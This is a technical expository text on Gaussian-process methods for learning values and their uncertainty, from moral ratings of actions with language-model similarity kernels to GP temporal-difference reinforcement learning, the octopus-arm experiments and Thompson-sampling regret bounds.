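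Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use posterior means in place of raw estimates. To see why it works, let $\hat{x}$ be the option with the highest posterior mean. The choice depends only on the data $y$, so once the data are known, $\hat{x}$ is a fixed option and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\hat{x}) \mid y\right] = \mu(\hat{x}).$$

The expected disappointment is zero for every possible dataset, no matter how many options there were. This also holds for a GP, even at points that nobody has rated. It does not hold for the sampled values in Thompson sampling. In the choice between A and B, the chosen option's sampled value averages 1.72, but its true value averages 1.18.

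The proof assumes that the true values really do follow the posterior. Suppose the model assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 1 and that errors do too, so it halves every estimate. The errors are as assumed, but the true values may be less spread out:

| Actual standard deviation of true values | Best of 3: predicted value | Best of 3: true value | Best of 30: predicted value | Best of 30: true value |
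|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as assumed) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 1.14 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 1.02 | 0 |

If the prior is wrong in this direction, the curse returns, and a wider search makes it worse. Demski therefore argues that calibration removes predictable disappointment, and that Bayesian methods don't guarantee calibration unless one of their hypotheses is true.

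An agent can try to learn the prior from the options themselves. In the middle row of the table, the estimates would have a variance of about 1.25 instead of the 2 that the model implies, and thirty estimates would be fair evidence that the assumed spread is too wide. Gelman recommends hierarchical Bayesian models, which make this correction automatically. Fitting a GP's prior variance by marginal likelihood makes much the same correction.

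That works only for the parts of the prior that the data can test. In the example of ten honest, kind actions, we could replace the independent prior with one in which the two weights have a correlation of 0.98 and their sum has the same variance as before. This assumes that honesty and kindness are worth about the same. The new prior has the same marginal likelihood as the old one and makes identical predictions for every honest, kind action, but the standard deviation for an honest, unkind action falls from 1.41 to 0.14. Option B now appears almost certain to be worth about 1.3. It has the higher mean and the higher lower bound, Thompson sampling chooses it 96% of the time, and its standard deviation is too small to make the agent ask a question.

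## Learning moral ratings of fifty actions

Gaussian process regression needs a kernel, and Wynn and colleagues tested getting it from a language model. In their main experiment, the value function is the average rating that a group of people gives to an action.

### The actions, the ratings and the kernels

The fifty actions come from the Justice part of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments. Wynn and colleagues rewrote each situation as something an agent could do, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" or "Stomp on the vegetables in your vegetable patch". Online participants rated every action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, popularity and difficulty, with 20 people per scale. Another 200 people judged the similarity of pairs of actions, with more than 20 judgments for each of the 1,225 pairs.

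Twenty language models supplied similarities for the same pairs. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn text into vectors, and the distances between vectors gave the similarities. The other four were GPT models, which were asked directly how related two actions were. Wynn and colleagues call the agreement between a model's similarities and the human ones "representational alignment" and measure it by Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. GPT-4 had the highest alignment, at 0.396, followed by GPT-4o at 0.363. Two embedding models tied for the lowest, at 0.063.

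The agent used one of these similarity matrices as a fixed kernel. For up to 1,000 steps, it used Thompson sampling to choose among ten actions from a set of 25. After each choice, it received the action's average human rating plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the 100-point scale. It then chose among the other 25 actions, for which it had received no feedback. A choice counted as bad if people had rated the action below 50.

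### Simulations with a known answer

Before using human data, Wynn and colleagues ran more than 2,300 simulations. Each of 50 imaginary actions had a random morality score $m_i$ between −3 and 3, and the ideal kernel was $6 - |m_i - m_j|$. To reduce alignment, they replaced some of the scores with random numbers before calculating the similarities. A run ended once the agent had chosen a best action five times in a row.

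With GP regression, alignment correlated with the average reward (0.647), the number of immoral actions (−0.696) and the time taken to learn (−0.611). Kernel regression and support vector regression, which predict values without a posterior variance, gave somewhat stronger correlations (0.711 and 0.750 for average reward). When alignment was low enough, the agent did worse than a baseline that learned about each action separately, so generalising with a bad kernel can be worse than not generalising.

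These results are almost guaranteed, because the ideal kernel is calculated from the scores that the agent is supposed to learn. The human similarity judgments are a fairer test, because the people who made them did not see any ratings.

### Results with human ratings

The table gives the correlation between a language model's alignment and the average reward of an agent that used the model's similarities. The last two columns use alignment measured on only some of the pairs.

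| Value | While learning, all pairs | Unseen actions, all pairs | Unseen actions, pairs of learning actions | Unseen actions, learning–unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
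| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten values, agents with more human-like similarities made better choices among unseen actions, and fewer bad ones. The pattern was weaker during learning, and for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, better-aligned agents took slightly more bad actions as they learned. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents took more actions rated just under 50 but far fewer rated near 0.

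Difficulty is the exception. The paper describes the difficulty results on unseen actions as not statistically significant, but a correlation of −0.24, or −0.48 on the learning pairs, is stronger than several that it counts as significant. Taken at face value, these negative correlations mean that human-like similarities made the agent worse at finding difficult actions. The proposed explanation is that difficulty depends on each person's abilities, so an average rating doesn't reflect anything that people share.

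The significance levels need careful interpretation. A correlation of 0.13 across 20 models could not be significant at $p < 0.0001$, so the calculation must treat individual runs as data points. Repeated runs with the same kernel give no new evidence about other kernels, and 13 of the 20 models come from a single software library.

Wynn and colleagues provide better evidence that the kernel itself matters. They gradually blended each embedding model's similarities with the human ones, and performance improved for every model. But alignment isn't the only factor, since GPT-3.5's similarities worked well as a kernel in an earlier version of the experiment even though their alignment was only 0.147.

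A control experiment used a kernel that compared only the lengths of the descriptions. When the reward was morality, the agent with human similarities took about 38 bad actions while learning, and the agent with the length kernel took 594. When the reward was description length, the agent with human similarities took 72 bad actions and the agent with the length kernel took 31. How well a kernel works therefore depends on the value function being learned. On unseen descriptions, though, the length kernel did slightly worse than human similarities even at predicting length (an average reward of 44 against 48). Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a few unlucky divisions of the actions into two sets, which can affect results when a sample has only 25 actions.

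Nine chat models also played the game directly, with the earlier actions and rewards given as text. Most of them averaged less than one immoral action, so they could evidently predict roughly how people would rate these actions before receiving any feedback. For ordinary moral opinions, a GP that learns from scratch offers little advantage over asking such a model. The GP could be more useful where a person's values differ from the usual ones, or where the model's similarity judgments are wrong.

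### Why similarities to the new action matter most

The theory in the paper starts from the GP prediction given earlier for a new action equally similar to two rated ones,

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_*\,(y_1 + y_2)}{v + c},$$

where $c_*$ is its similarity to each of them, $c$ is their similarity to each other, and $v$ is their variance. If the agent's value of $c_*$ is wrong by $\varepsilon$, the prediction changes by

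$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(y_1 + y_2)}{v + c}.$$

If instead $c$ is too high by $\varepsilon$, the prediction falls by

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, c_*\,(y_1 + y_2)}{(v + c)(v + c + \varepsilon)}.$$

The second expression is the first multiplied by $c_*/(v + c + \varepsilon)$, which is normally less than 1. For example, with two ratings of $+1$, $v = 1.01$, $c = 0.5$ and $c_* = 0.6$, the prediction is 0.79. Raising $c_*$ by 0.2 raises it to 1.06, while raising $c$ by 0.2 lowers it only to 0.70. The effect of $c_*$ is larger because it determines how much of the ratings carries over to the new action, whereas $c$ only determines how redundant the two ratings are.

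Wynn and colleagues extend the conclusion to any number of rated actions, but the formula they print for that case doesn't reduce to the one above when there are two. If all the rated actions have variance 1, the correct prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_* \sum_i y_i}{1 + (n - 1)c},$$

and with this formula the conclusion can reverse. Suppose there are 25 ratings of $+1$, with $c = 0.2$ and $c_* = 0.4$, which gives a prediction of 1.72. Lowering all 25 similarities to the new action by 0.05 reduces it to 1.51. Raising all 300 similarities among the rated actions by 0.05 reduces it further, to 1.43. An error in any single similarity still does more harm if it involves the new action, but there are many more pairs of old actions, and errors in the same direction add up.

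Errors in a real language model's similarities presumably go in both directions and partly cancel. The last two columns of the table show that, for every value except difficulty, performance on unseen actions depended more on the pairs of one learning and one unseen action than on the pairs of two learning actions, which fits the original conclusion.

If two similarity matrices have the same average and spread, and their correlation is $\rho$, their entries typically differ by $\sqrt{2(1 - \rho)}$ times the spread. This typical error is 1.10 times the spread for GPT-4, treating its rank correlation as an ordinary one, and 1.37 times for the worst models. A perfect match would give 0 and an unrelated matrix 1.41, so even the best kernel here was much closer to an unrelated one than to the human one.

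### The experiment did not test the uncertainty

Only the theory and simulations used GP regression, while the reported results with human ratings came from kernel regression. This makes little difference to the predictions because, as Wynn and colleagues note, a GP's posterior mean has the same formula as kernel ridge regression's prediction. But kernel regression has no posterior variance, so the Thompson sampling in those runs cannot have drawn from a GP posterior.

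Wynn and colleagues do not measure calibration in the paper or its appendix. They do not count how often intervals contained the human ratings, or compare standard deviations with errors. The experiment is good evidence that the kernel affects what an agent learns from a few ratings, but not that the agent would be more uncertain where its predictions are less accurate.

There is reason to doubt that it would, because the same similarities determine the variance. Suppose one action has a rating with noise variance 0.01, and the prior variance is 1. If the kernel gives a new action a similarity of 0.9 to the rated one, the posterior variance is

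$$1 - \frac{0.9^2}{1.01} = 0.198.$$

If the true similarity is 0.1, the variance should be 0.990 and the standard deviation 0.99. The agent would report a standard deviation of 0.44, so if it asks a person only when the standard deviation exceeds 0.5, it would not ask. Its 90% intervals would contain the true value only about 43% of the time.

Understating a similarity is a much less serious mistake. If the kernel gives 0.1 when the true similarity is 0.9, the intervals are wide and contain the true value about 93% of the time. The agent wastes a useful rating but doesn't become over-confident. So if a designer cares most about avoiding false confidence, understating similarities is safer than overstating them.

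Representational alignment does not detect this problem because it depends only on how the similarities are ranked. Similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 align perfectly with similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but with the rating above, the third action has a posterior variance of 0.91 under the first set and 0.20 under the second. A language model could therefore have perfect alignment and still produce badly calibrated uncertainty.

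Human similarity judgments may also fail to form a valid kernel. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that such judgments violate the rules that distances obey. For example, people might give hiding an affair a similarity of 0.9 to hiding a surprise party (both are secrets) and 0.9 to having an affair (both are betrayals), but see no similarity between hiding the party and having an affair. If the agent has ratings for hiding the party and having an affair, the formula gives hiding the affair a variance of −0.60, which is impossible. Researchers can repair the similarity matrix by setting its negative eigenvalues to zero, but this changes the similarities that people gave.

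### Similar wording, different values

Small changes in wording can make a language model's similarity estimates badly wrong. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter. Human participants and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, then rated both versions, with negative numbers for immoral actions.

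| Original and altered scenario | Human average | GPT-4o-mini average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Always paying off debts before buying things for oneself → before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |

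Although these are ratings rather than similarities, the model evidently treated the two actions in each pair as nearly the same. A GP whose kernel did the same would extend the approval of paying debts to letting children go hungry, with a small standard deviation.

*Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) describes the same difficulty in chemistry. A GP on fixed language-model embeddings can perform poorly if the embeddings don't reflect chemical similarity, because the GP can adjust its length-scale and noise but not the embeddings themselves. The paper proposes a deep kernel, which learns the representation along with the GP, but fifty ratings are not much data for learning a representation.

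The participants in Wynn and colleagues' survey judged how similar two actions were in general, and the agent used the same matrix of these judgments for all ten values. But starting a café and enjoying a tidy house may be equally moral but not equally difficult. This could explain the failure on difficulty just as well as differences between people's abilities could.

Language models can also mix up kinds of value that people keep apart. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote sentences in which moral goodness and grammatical correctness varied independently. Human ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. For example, it gave lower grammar ratings to grammatical sentences about abandoning one's children. Closed models did not show this effect for grammar, but several did for economic value, rating objects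 as cheaper when they appeared beside a wrongdoing. A kernel built from a model's internal activations could have the same problem, so that ratings of one kind of value would affect predictions of another.

Researchers now study how to measure similarity so that it predicts generalisation. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) reports correlations above 0.9 between a fine-tuned model's moral judgments on new cases and the similarity of its internal representations of those cases to those of its training cases. This suggests that such a model generalises somewhat like a kernel method, although it doesn't show that the judgments are right.

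Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied similarity between whole values, such as those in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four base models on one value at a time, for 49 values, measured how far each model's behaviour shifted on 66 values, and tested which measure of similarity best predicted the shifts. Embeddings of the values' written descriptions barely predicted the shifts, with a correlation of 0.05. These embeddings came from all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the embedding models that Wynn and colleagues had used as a kernel. Embeddings of example behaviour did better, and the best measures, which used the model's internal activations while it applied a value, reached 0.45.

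A kernel has to be symmetric, but training on one value may affect a second more than the reverse, so no symmetric measure could predict the shifts perfectly. Liu and colleagues put the highest score a symmetric measure could reach at 0.89, so requiring symmetry loses little compared with the gap between 0.45 and 0.89.

### What an average of twenty people hides

Wynn and colleagues averaged the 20 ratings of each action before the agent saw them. If ten people rate an action 0 and ten rate it 100, the agent learns a value of 50, just as it would if everyone had rated it 50. The feedback then has a standard deviation of only 1, so repeated trials make the agent almost certain that the value is 50, even though no one gave that rating.

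People's moral ratings of the same action can differ widely. In the data from Schröder and colleagues, paying debts before buying food for one's children has an average rating of −0.32 and a standard deviation of 2.34. Clearly good and clearly bad actions average around 3 and −3 on the same scale. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the scenario had a standard deviation of only 0.06, so sampling a language model repeatedly would not reveal the disagreement either.

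Averaging also sits awkwardly with the purpose of the experiment, which was to model an assistant that adapts to one person. A GP whose input identifies the rater $r$ can learn the differences between people, for instance with the kernel

$$k\big((x, r), (x', r')\big) = k(x, x')\left(0.6 + 0.4\,[r = r']\right),$$

where the bracket is 1 for the same person and 0 otherwise. Two people's values for an action then have a correlation of 0.6. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, ratings from 20 people reduce the standard deviation of their shared opinion to 0.15. But the standard deviation of a twenty-first person's value is still 0.65, and no number of ratings from other people can bring it below 0.63. An agent that took the average for that person's value would understate its uncertainty by a factor of four.

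*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), a Bayesian analysis of more than 250,000 moral annotations, treats human disagreement as aleatoric. That is reasonable for someone who wants a label for a text, but for an assistant with a single owner, much of this disagreement is epistemic because the assistant can ask the owner.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) adds a layer for each annotator to BERT, a language model for classifying text, and finds that disagreement about moral content follows learnable patterns. However, the method requires knowing who the annotator is, and averaging the individual predictions back into one label introduced noise. If the annotator is unknown, a model could instead predict the spread of ratings from the text, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) does. This would at least distinguish an action that everyone finds neutral from one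 that divides people.

None of these methods can represent people who were never asked. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings come from English-speaking internet users in the United States and cannot represent all perspectives, and that the actions come from a dataset about justice, only one part of morality. They suggest studying whether aligning an agent with one person's similarity judgments would help it learn that person's values. But fifty actions form 1,225 pairs, so judging their similarity would take the person far more time than rating the actions.

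## Estimating long-run value from a stream of rewards

Unlike the people in Wynn and colleagues' survey, who could score an action directly, a reinforcement learning agent isn't given a score for each state. It has to estimate a state's value, the expected discounted reward under its current policy (its rule for choosing actions), from the rewards alone. For example, a chess program that gets 1 for a winning move and 0 for every other move must use the final results to work out how good the earlier positions were.

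A learner could wait until the game ends, add up the discounted rewards that followed each position, and treat that sum, called the return, as a noisy estimate of the position's value. This is Monte Carlo estimation, and ordinary GP regression can use the returns as data. Temporal difference learning can update its estimates before the game ends, because a state's value equals the expected reward there plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. *Bayes Meets Bellman* (Engel, Mannor and Meir, 2003) combined this idea with a GP prior over value functions.

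### Rewards as differences between values

Suppose the agent gets reward $r$ in state $x$ and moves to state $x'$. If the next state is not random, then

$$r = V(x) - \gamma V(x') + \text{noise},$$

so each reward is a noisy measurement of a difference between two values. For a sequence of states, these equations combine into

$$r = HV + N, \qquad H = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -\gamma & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -\gamma & \cdots & 0 \\ \vdots & & & & \vdots \\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & 1 & -\gamma \end{bmatrix},$$

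where $V$ is the vector of values of the visited states and $N$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Multiplying a Gaussian vector by a fixed matrix and adding independent Gaussian noise gives another Gaussian vector. The rewards and the values are therefore jointly Gaussian, and conditioning works as it did for ratings. Write $K$ for the kernel matrix of the visited states and $k_x$ for the kernel values between them and a state $x$. Then

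$$\text{mean of } V(x) = k_x^\top H^\top (HKH^\top + \Sigma)^{-1} r,$$

$$\text{covariance of } V(x) \text{ and } V(x') = k(x, x') - k_x^\top H^\top (HKH^\top + \Sigma)^{-1} H k_{x'}.$$

If $\gamma = 0$, a state's value is just its expected reward, and these become the formulas for ratings. As before, the observed rewards affect the mean but not the covariance.

### A chain of two states

An agent starts in state A, moves to state B, and then the episode ends. The reward is 0 at A and 1 at B, and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the true values are 0.9 and 1. Let the two values have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise variance be 0.1. Nothing follows B, so its reward measures $V(B)$ alone:

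$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad HKH^\top + \Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} 1.91 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1.1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

After one episode, the posterior is:

| State | True value | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.148 | 0.38 |
| B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.29 |

State A gave no reward, but its estimated value is 0.70 because it leads to B. The posterior covariance between the two values is 0.070, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.62. This correlation comes entirely from the transition between the states, because the prior treated them as unrelated.

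Uncertainty about $V(B)$ also contributes 0.057 to the variance of $V(A)$, which would be 0.091 if we knew $V(B)$ exactly. Now suppose the agent starts a second episode in B and gets another reward of 1. The estimate of $V(A)$ rises to 0.75 and its variance falls to 0.122, even though the agent hasn't returned to A.

Information also flows forwards, from A to B. B's own reward alone would give an estimate of 0.91 for its value. The zero reward at A and the prior mean of zero for $V(A)$ lower this estimate to 0.85. More data would remove this error in the chain, but a similar effect becomes permanent when transitions are random.

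### Random transitions

Suppose state A leads to G or L with equal probability. G gives a reward of 1, L gives a reward of 0, and then the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values are 0.45 for A, 1 for G and 0 for L.

The 2003 model treats every move from A to G as evidence that $V(A)$ is close to $0.9\,V(G)$, and every move from A to L as evidence that $V(A)$ is close to $0.9\,V(L)$. These can't both be true, so the fit lowers the estimate of $V(G)$ and raises the estimate of $V(L)$. After 100 episodes, half through G and half through L, with the same priors and noise variance as before, the posterior mean for $V(G)$ is 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The true value is almost six standard deviations away. Further episodes make this worse, because the mean settles near 0.78 while the standard deviation shrinks towards zero.

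Engel, Mannor and Meir (2005), in *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes*, fixed the problem by changing the noise. They split the return from a state into its mean $V(x)$ and a remainder $\Delta V(x)$, which represents good or bad luck from that state onwards. The return from $x$ is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from $x'$, so

$$r = V(x) - \gamma V(x') + \left[\Delta V(x) - \gamma\,\Delta V(x')\right].$$

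The luck at $x'$ appears in the noise of two consecutive rewards, with opposite signs. If the remainders are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise covariance is

$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 HH^\top.$$

Within an episode, each noise term has variance $\sigma^2(1 + \gamma^2)$, has covariance $-\gamma\sigma^2$ with its neighbours, and is uncorrelated with all other noise terms. The rest of the model is unchanged. In the example, the estimate for G becomes 0.998.

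Engel and colleagues compared the two models on a random walk along ten states. The agent started at state 1, stepped right with probability $p$ and otherwise left, and got a reward of about 1 per step until it reached state 10. They tested ten settings of $p$ between 0.55 and 1, repeating a 400-episode run ten times for each. At $p = 1$, where nothing is random, the two models had the same low error. At lower settings, the 2003 model's error stopped falling before the hundredth episode because its estimates settled on wrong values, while the 2005 model's estimates remained consistent.

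The new noise works because multiplying $r = HV + N$ by $H^{-1}$ turns the rewards of a complete episode into returns and the correlated noise into independent noise. The 2005 model is therefore the same as GP regression on Monte Carlo returns, in a form that an agent can update at every step, as Engel, Mannor and Meir also show in a longer paper, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Methods*.

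Because of this equivalence, the 2005 model, which handles random transitions, loses the sharing of information between successive states that made temporal differences attractive. For the chain from A to B with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, it estimates values of 0.82 and 0.91, with a variance of 0.091 for each state and a covariance of zero. An extra episode that starts in B therefore provides no information about A unless the kernel links the two states.

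Its independence assumption is also wrong, because returns along one trajectory share rewards. Suppose ten states in a row lead to a fair coin flip that pays $+1$ or $-1$, with no discounting. The true value of every state is 0. Suppose also that the kernel treats all ten states as having the same value, with prior variance 1, and that $\sigma^2 = 1$, the correct variance of the return. After one winning flip, the model has ten returns of $+1$ and treats them as independent, so it estimates a value of 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Counting the flip once would give 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.71.

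Engel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is clearly wrong in most realistic problems, but point out that Monte Carlo estimates still converge to the right values. This supports the posterior mean but not the standard deviation, which will usually be too small when the same chance events affect the returns from neighbouring states.

### Storing only the states that add information

An agent that learns as it acts cannot keep inverting a matrix with a row for every step it has ever taken. Engel and colleagues' online method keeps a dictionary of representative states. When the agent reaches a new state $x$, the method calculates

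$$\delta = k(x, x) - \tilde{k}_x^\top \tilde{K}^{-1} \tilde{k}_x,$$

where $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{k}_x$ contain kernel values for the dictionary states only. This is the posterior variance that $x$ would have if we knew the values of all the dictionary states exactly. If $\delta$ exceeds a threshold $\nu$, the state joins the dictionary. Otherwise the method represents it as a weighted combination of dictionary states, so the reward received there still counts.

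For example, suppose the kernel is squared-exponential with length-scale 1 and prior variance 1, the dictionary holds one state, and $\nu = 0.1$. A new state 0.2 away has $\delta = 0.04$, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm doesn't add it to the dictionary. It would add a state 0.5 away, which has $\delta = 0.22$. The computation time for each step now depends on the size of the dictionary instead of the length of the agent's history.

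The test for adding a state to the dictionary depends only on where the state is, not on the reward received there. A new state very close to a familiar one is therefore left out even if its reward is very bad, and that reward is spread over its neighbours. *Sparse Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Learning for Marine Robot Navigation* (2018) replaces the dictionary with stand-in states whose positions are optimised, which is one of many such approximations for GPs.

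### Choosing actions with GPSARSA

Knowing the value of each state does not tell an agent what to do, unless it can also predict where each action leads. The 2005 paper therefore introduces GPSARSA, which learns the value of each pair of a state and an action. The name comes from SARSA, a standard algorithm that does the same without a GP. The equations stay as they were, with pairs in place of states, and the kernel becomes a product:

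$$k\big((x, u), (x', u')\big) = k_{\text{state}}(x, x')\; k_{\text{action}}(u, u').$$

Experience with one action therefore carries over to similar actions in similar states.

Engel and colleagues tested GPSARSA in a maze on a unit square. The agent could move 0.1 in any direction, with a random error of up to 30 degrees, and lost 1 point for each step before it reached the goal. Their action kernel equals 1 for identical directions and falls to a constant $b$ for opposite ones. It is linear in the direction of movement, so an exact formula gives the direction with the highest estimated value without a search. The agent usually took that direction, but explored with probability $\varepsilon = 10/(10 + T)$, where $T$ was the number of successful episodes so far.

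The experiment ran for 200 episodes of up to 100 steps each, and the dictionary levelled off at 150 to 160 pairs. The paper maps the posterior mean, the posterior variance and the learned directions, but doesn't check the maze values against true ones. There is reason to doubt the variances. The estimated values go down to about −60, which is 19 prior standard deviations from the prior mean of zero, yet the contours on the variance map run only from 0.05 to 0.2. Under the model, the return from every state also has a standard deviation of 1, which seems far too small for a state at least sixty steps from the goal, since every step has a random error.

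Another problem is that GPSARSA's model assumes a fixed policy, while the agent keeps changing its policy as it learns. The share of exploratory moves falls from 100% at $T = 0$ to 5% after 190 successes. The GP still treats the early rewards as evidence about the current policy, so its intervals can be narrow around the value of a mixture of old policies.

The agent in the maze also did not use its uncertainty to choose actions. Engel's workshop slides, *Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Learning* (2006), still listed how to use value uncertainty as an open challenge. One answer is Thompson sampling, which *Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Using Gaussian Process* (Fan, Chen and Wang, 2018) applies to the same model. The agent draws a value for each available action from the posterior and takes the action with the highest draw. Each draw is conditional on the values already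 drawn in that episode, so the agent acts on one consistent value function throughout.

Another approach keeps an explicit policy with adjustable parameters. *Bayesian Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Ghavamzadeh, Engel and Valko, 2016) uses the GP over action values to estimate how to change those parameters. This estimate is a distribution over the direction of improvement, with its own covariance. The paper extends conference papers from 2006 and 2007.

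### The octopus arm

Mazes have two dimensions, and it was unclear whether the method would work with many more. In *Learning to Control an Octopus Arm with Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Methods*, Engel, Szabo and Volkinshtein tried it on a simulated octopus arm that moved in a plane. The arm had ten compartments and 22 point masses, each with two coordinates and two velocities, for a total of 88 state variables.

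The agent chose one of a few fixed patterns of muscle activation every 0.4 seconds, for at most 4 seconds. It gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for each step spent elsewhere, with a further penalty for energy use. The kernel was a third-degree polynomial, $(x^\top x' + 1)^3$, which is equivalent to using a weighted sum of 121,485 features. After each training episode, Engel and colleagues tested the learned policy from 100 starting positions.

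| Task | Best success rate | Training episodes needed | Final dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed base, no gravity, any part of the arm may touch the goal | 100% | 10 | about 200 states |
| Fixed base, gravity, goal further away | 100% | 20 | about 350 states |
| Rotating base, gravity, only the tip counts | 99% | 270 | about 600 states |
| Rotating base, no gravity, obstacle in the way | 40% | about 1,000 | not reported |

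The agent solved the easiest task after at most 100 decisions, but it relied on a simulator in a way that a real robot could not. At each decision, it ran the simulator forward for every available action and picked the action with the best sum of reward and estimated value of the next state. These experiments did not use GPSARSA.

In the obstacle task, Engel and colleagues note that some test positions were so close to the obstacle that a collision was unavoidable. The rewards may also have contributed to the collisions, because touching the obstacle ended the episode with a penalty of 2 points. An arm with little chance of reaching the goal soon would therefore lose less by crashing than by trying for three more steps.

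The program used the posterior variance only to choose where episodes started. At the end of each episode, it drew ten states at random from the dictionary and started the next episode from the one with the highest variance. This directs practice towards the states whose values are least certain. The paper does not compare this method with starting from random dictionary states, so its good results support the value estimates more than the variances. *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea, using a GP over state values to decide which states to collect more data from, and leaves the choice of actions to a separate policy.

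### What the posterior variance leaves out

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the variance as a measure of the accuracy of the value estimates. That is correct if the kernel and noise model are right and accuracy refers to the value of the policy that produced the data.

The best possible policy may have quite different values from the policy being followed. A delivery robot that always takes the long road can become certain of how long its trips take without learning anything about a short cut. Even GPSARSA's estimate for turning into the short cut assumes the robot then returns to its usual behaviour, so a good first step can look bad because of what the robot would do next.

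The variance also covers only epistemic uncertainty, which Engel and colleagues call extrinsic, and excludes the intrinsic randomness of the environment. If a policy wins or loses 100 points on a fair coin flip, its value is 0, and the standard deviation of the value estimate approaches 0 with enough data. An agent that maximises $\mu - \beta\sigma$ would then apply almost no penalty for the gamble's risk.

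Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control*, use this variance to control a simulated chemical reactor. Their controller plans a few steps ahead and uses a GP to estimate the cost of everything after that. The GP learns from returns in simulated runs with random disturbances. Because the controller minimises cost, it adds uncertainty instead of subtracting it, and scores the end of each plan by $\mu + \kappa\sigma$. A positive $\kappa$ makes it avoid states whose future cost is uncertain.

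With a suitably chosen $\kappa$ and a rule that rejected any new policy that did worse than the best so far, the controller reduced squared tracking error by an average of 81% over five random seeds, compared with a controller that did not estimate later costs. The figure therefore combines the benefits of learning the value function and penalising uncertainty.

Li and Lee call $\sigma$ epistemic uncertainty "conditional on the fitted GP model". That condition matters because, after the first round, the training targets blend new returns with the previous GP's predictions. The blending prevents the policy from swinging back and forth between rounds. But the new GP treats the blended targets as data, so an error in the old predictions can carry over without widening the new intervals.

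All these methods also take the reward as given. If the reward leaves out something people care about, more experience makes the agent more certain of the wrong value. Learning the reward from human choices is a separate problem.

### A regret bound for Thompson sampling

In 2005, Engel and colleagues left the convergence of their method for future work. Later research has studied regret, which is the total reward an agent loses, compared with the best policy, while it learns. Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, prove a bound for an agent that models the environment and calculates values from the model. One GP with several outputs covers both the reward and the next state. In each episode of $H$ steps, the agent:

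1. samples one complete reward function and one complete transition function from the posterior;
2. works backwards from the last step to find the best action in every state, as if the sample were the truth;
3. follows that policy for the whole episode, then updates the GP with what it observed.

After $K$ episodes, or $T = KH$ steps, the regret is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most a constant times

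$$\log(Tm/\delta)\,\sqrt{T\,\Gamma(T)},$$

where $m$ is the number of outputs. $\Gamma(T)$ is the most information that $T$ observations could provide about the unknown functions, and it depends on the kernel. A kernel that allows rougher functions has a larger $\Gamma(T)$, because there is more to learn.

For the squared-exponential kernel, the bound grows as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the average loss per step takes four times as many steps. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$ and $d$-dimensional inputs, it grows as $T^{(\nu + d)/(2\nu + d)}$. With $\nu = 2.5$, halving the average loss takes about 9 times as many steps in 3 dimensions, 64 times as many in 10, and about 160 billion times as many in 88, the dimension of the octopus arm problem.

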